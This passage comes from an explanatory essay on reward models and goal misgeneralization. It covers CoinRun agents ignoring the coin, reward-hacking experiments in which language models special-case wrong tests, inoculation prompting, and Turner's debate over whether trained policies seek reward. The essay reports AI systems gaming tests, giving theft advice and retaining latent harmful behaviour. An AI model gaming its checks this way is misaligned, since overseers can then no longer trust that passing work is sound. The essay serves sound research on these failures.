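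Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. This fits the theorem, because a policy in training can exploit a single weak area. However, they chose the category cut-off after the votes were in, so the result would have to be confirmed on another set of policies.

Two papers from 2026 report larger improvements. *R-Align* studies reward models that write out reasons before judging. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checks the reasons correlated at 0.947. The comparison includes the paper's own reward models, so part of that correlation may come from one family of models outperforming another. *Personalized RewardBench* tests how well a reward model follows individual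 users' preferences, and reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

### What an offline score can save

Malik and colleagues evaluated 160 reward models in about 30 GPU-hours. One PPO run took 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, which is enough compute for about 4,000 evaluations. Teams therefore have little reason to skip the evaluation, but they still have to decide how many of the candidates to use for policy training.

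Choosing the benchmark's top scorer from all 17 reward models would have produced a policy scoring 54.5, barely above the starting point of 54.1. Among the nine reward models from the policy's own lineage with matching prompts, the top scorer gives 59.8 and the best gives 60.7. Training on the top three of those nine and keeping the best policy gives 60.4 and takes 2,304 GPU-hours, compared with 6,912 for all nine. Picking three of the nine at random would have given at least 59.8, so within this group the benchmark was little better than chance. It was mainly useful for excluding the three weak reward models, which took a few minutes of computing each.

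## Correct rewards that leave unwanted behaviour

Every reward model in those comparisons had errors, which might explain any bad policy trained on it. But some systems behave badly even after training on a reward with no errors. They do well in training, then do something other than what the designer wanted when the levels, prompts or other players change.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The player starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO until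 the agents reached the coin reliably, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In the training levels, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments whether they were for reaching the coin or for reaching the right end. Its experience therefore fit both goals equally well, and "go right" is probably easier to learn.

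*CoinRun* (2023) gives rates for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the remaining 3.63 points.

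Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and the failure became much rarer. Randomizing the coin in more levels reduced it further. They did not change the reward function or the learning algorithm.

Another of their environments is a maze with keys and chests, where the agent earns reward only for opening a chest, which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sorg's queen bonus risked making a program pursue captures for their own sake, but this agent learned to pursue keys without any bonus for collecting them.

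In a third test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape, and the training reward is consistent with either.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

A policy that scores badly on new levels may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues separate this from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal by comparing two explanations for the path τ that the policy takes:

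p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over policies d that aim at nothing in particular

The weights η are prior probabilities, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. They computed both sums in a small grid. The probability of being an agent with a goal was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The sums are intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

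In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization without reference to rewards. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each value before it answers. Gopher also asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

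Shah and colleagues built most of their examples to fail, but found two in existing systems. One is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. They call it a possible example, because human raters may have preferred such answers during training. In the other, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent's input included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

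In another example, an agent chased by monsters earned 1 for each apple, lost 1 for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues warn that examples designed to produce such failures provide little evidence about how often they happen in practice.

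### Correct answers that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced unwanted behaviour on the same kind of task the model had trained on. Each task was a programming problem with some test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. A program can pass such a test only by returning the wrong answer for that input, which Azarbal and colleagues count as a hack.

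They first told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. From up to ten attempts per problem, they kept only the honest solutions. A language model judged which were honest, and Azarbal checked by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 answers, each with the model's written reasoning. They then fine-tuned models on these answers. For the control, they kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt. For the other version, they deleted it, so the honest answers appeared to follow from an ordinary request.

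On new problems of the same kind, the control model hacked less than before training, and the model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more. Fine-tuning on selected answers works roughly like giving a reward of 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a hack, and no hack received a reward.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the training answers. All of the answers ended in honest code, but about half mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Suppose a model talks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in 40% of those, so that it hacks in 4% of its answers overall. If training brings such talk to 50% of answers and halves the chance that it leads to a hack, the overall rate rises to 10%. For a model that starts with such talk in 60% of its answers and hacks in 60% of those, the same training lowers the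 overall rate from 36% to 15%. This would fit what Azarbal and colleagues saw in other models, where training on the same answers raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. All three still hacked more than models trained with the instruction left in.

A second possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that contain no visible sign of it. Azarbal later wrote that both causes were probably at work, and agreed with readers who suggested that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would help to separate them. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where hacks could be identified without a judge. But the data set is small, both versions use the same kind of problem, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly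 not why the leading models of the time hacked their tests.

The experiment differs from ordinary reinforcement learning with a correct reward, in which the model trains on answers it gave to the same prompt. Azarbal and colleagues stress that the training and test problems came from the same distribution, but the prompts that produced the training answers did not.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

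Changing the prompt between generation and training can also reduce misbehaviour. In the method described in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model generates answers under a prompt that doesn't encourage misbehaviour, and the update then treats those answers as responses to a prompt that does. The researchers tested it with rewards that could teach models to favour a known evaluation metric over sound work, write code that only passes the tests, or deceive. The models learned less of each behaviour, although the reward was unchanged. Reversing the two prompts strongly increased misbehaviour, as in the experiment with the honest answers.

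In inoculation prompting, according to Azarbal, the model generates answers under an instruction to misbehave and then trains on them with the same instruction in place. The developer removes the instruction only after training. Two papers from October 2025 share this name. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the one subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", covers models trained on examples of insecure code, which can make a model harmful in conversations unrelated to code. When the training prompt told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, the finished model did not show this harm with no system prompt, or with one that called it helpful, honest and harmless.

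The harmful behaviour was still in the model, though. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. Prompts that told the model it writes insecure code, or told it to write secure code, also brought the behaviour back to some degree.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", sketches why the instruction helps. Suppose a trait such as flattery has a strength from 0 to 10, and the reward is highest at 8. The model starts at 1 without the instruction and at 6 with it. Ordinary training would have to raise the trait by 7. Training with the instruction has to raise it by only 2, so the model ends up at 3 when the instruction is removed, if the whole change carries over. An instruction that brings out the trait more strongly leaves less for training to add, and in the paper's experiments such instructions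 tended to be followed by better behaviour after training. An instruction that also brought out a wanted trait, such as giving correct answers, would make the model learn less of that trait for the same reason.

In the flattery case, the reward itself is wrong because it reinforces behaviour the designer doesn't want. The method therefore belongs with the cases in which a reward unlike the objective trains an acceptable policy. A reward distance would give the reward the same bad score with or without the instruction.

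### Does a trained policy want reward?

Alex Turner offered a general explanation before any of the language-model experiments. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that an agent doesn't therefore come to want reward. The simplest policy-gradient update shows how the reward enters:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

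The return G is one number that sets how strongly to reinforce action a in state s. The rest of the formula depends on the policy network. When the CoinRun agent reaches the coin, the 10 points reinforce every jump and step to the right on the way, and the formula contains no information about what the points were for.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot was making decisions about rubbish when the reward arrived, so training strengthens its tendency to look for rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no particular reason to press it. Turner concludes that reward works as a schedule of reinforcement, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. He cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards represent preferences. The shaped lock supports his argument,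 because nobody values the third press of four for itself.

Critics mostly dispute Turner's prediction about what agents will want. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that an agent that understands the world and chooses whatever it expects will be rewarded will tend to outscore one that just tries to do the task, so training should favour the first kind over time. Developers add to this pressure when they keep the models with the best scores. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that go to red objects.

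Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that this depends on how often reward and task differ. If they differ only when an AI seizes control of its own reward, training may never reveal the difference. If human ratings differ a little from the task on nearly every answer, a model that thinks about its raters gains a little each time. The language models that learned to invent confident details when their reward model favoured such details fit both accounts, because following the reward's errors doesn't show whether they were aiming at reward.

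In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. Other methods, such as Q-learning, estimate future reward and use the estimate to choose actions. Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward itself and would seek it. He was betting on what a planning program would do and had not run the experiment.

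Steven Byrnes took a position in between and would weaken Turner's claim from "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily try". If an agent's first few rewards all come with finished tasks, it may come to want finished tasks, reward, or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. For learners with a value function, he distinguishes two errors. The reward function may reward the wrong thing, or it may be right while the learned value function generalises wrongly to new situations.

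Langosco and colleagues found the second error in CoinRun. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a network called the critic to estimate future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. A planner that relied on this critic would have gone to the wall at the end of the level and ignored the coin. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, so the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

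The reward function was already correct, so a better one would not have fixed this. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels did help. Once training included levels where the coin was not at the end, the agent's goal largely matched the reward, which also counts against a strong reading of Turner.

Turner, who had suggested the idea for Azarbal's experiment and mentored it, called the result a win for his view. A reader objected that the experiment shows only that training on an answer makes its written reasoning more likely. The network may produce that text through different computations from those that produced it originally, so a separate test would be needed to check Turner's claim that reward strengthens the computations inside the network.

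### What each standard can detect

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designer intends, the one used in training, and the one revealed by the system's behaviour. A reward distance compares the first two. In CoinRun the training reward matched the designer's objective, so the distance is 0 whether the coin is placed at random in 2% of the training levels or in none. EPIC's regret bound covers new environments, but only for policies that are optimal there, and the agent that ran past the coin was not optimal.

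Testing the trained policy compares the first objective with the third, but only in the situations the test includes. Gleave and colleagues warn that a wrong reward can train a policy that looks good, but here there is no better reward to find. Retraining from scratch on the same levels doesn't help either, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds.

| Trained system | A check it passes | A check it fails |
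|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Levels with the coin at the end | Levels with the coin in a random place |
| Shield collector | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps |
| Agent with a partner | A partner that knows the order | A partner that takes the wrong order |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on honest code | Its training answers, all honest | Its own new answers to similar problems |
| Inoculated model | Ordinary system prompts | "You are evil", or prompts about writing code |

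In the fourth row, seeing the unwanted behaviour didn't require new problems that differed from the old ones. It was enough to look at what the model wrote after training instead of the answers the reward had approved.

The condition for an adequate reward therefore has to name two sets of environments, the ones for training and the ones that matter:

E[J(L(R, B, P_train))] ≥ c, averaged over environments from P_test

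The CoinRun reward fails this condition when the coin is always at the end of the level in P_train and can be anywhere in P_test. The same function can pass if the coin is moved in some of the training levels, so a supporter of the fidelity standard can fairly say that the levels caused the first failure, not the reward. The designer still has to choose P_test, and Shah and colleagues note that many features stay fixed in any training set without anyone noticing. A designer who had thought to test the coin's position would probably have varied it in training.
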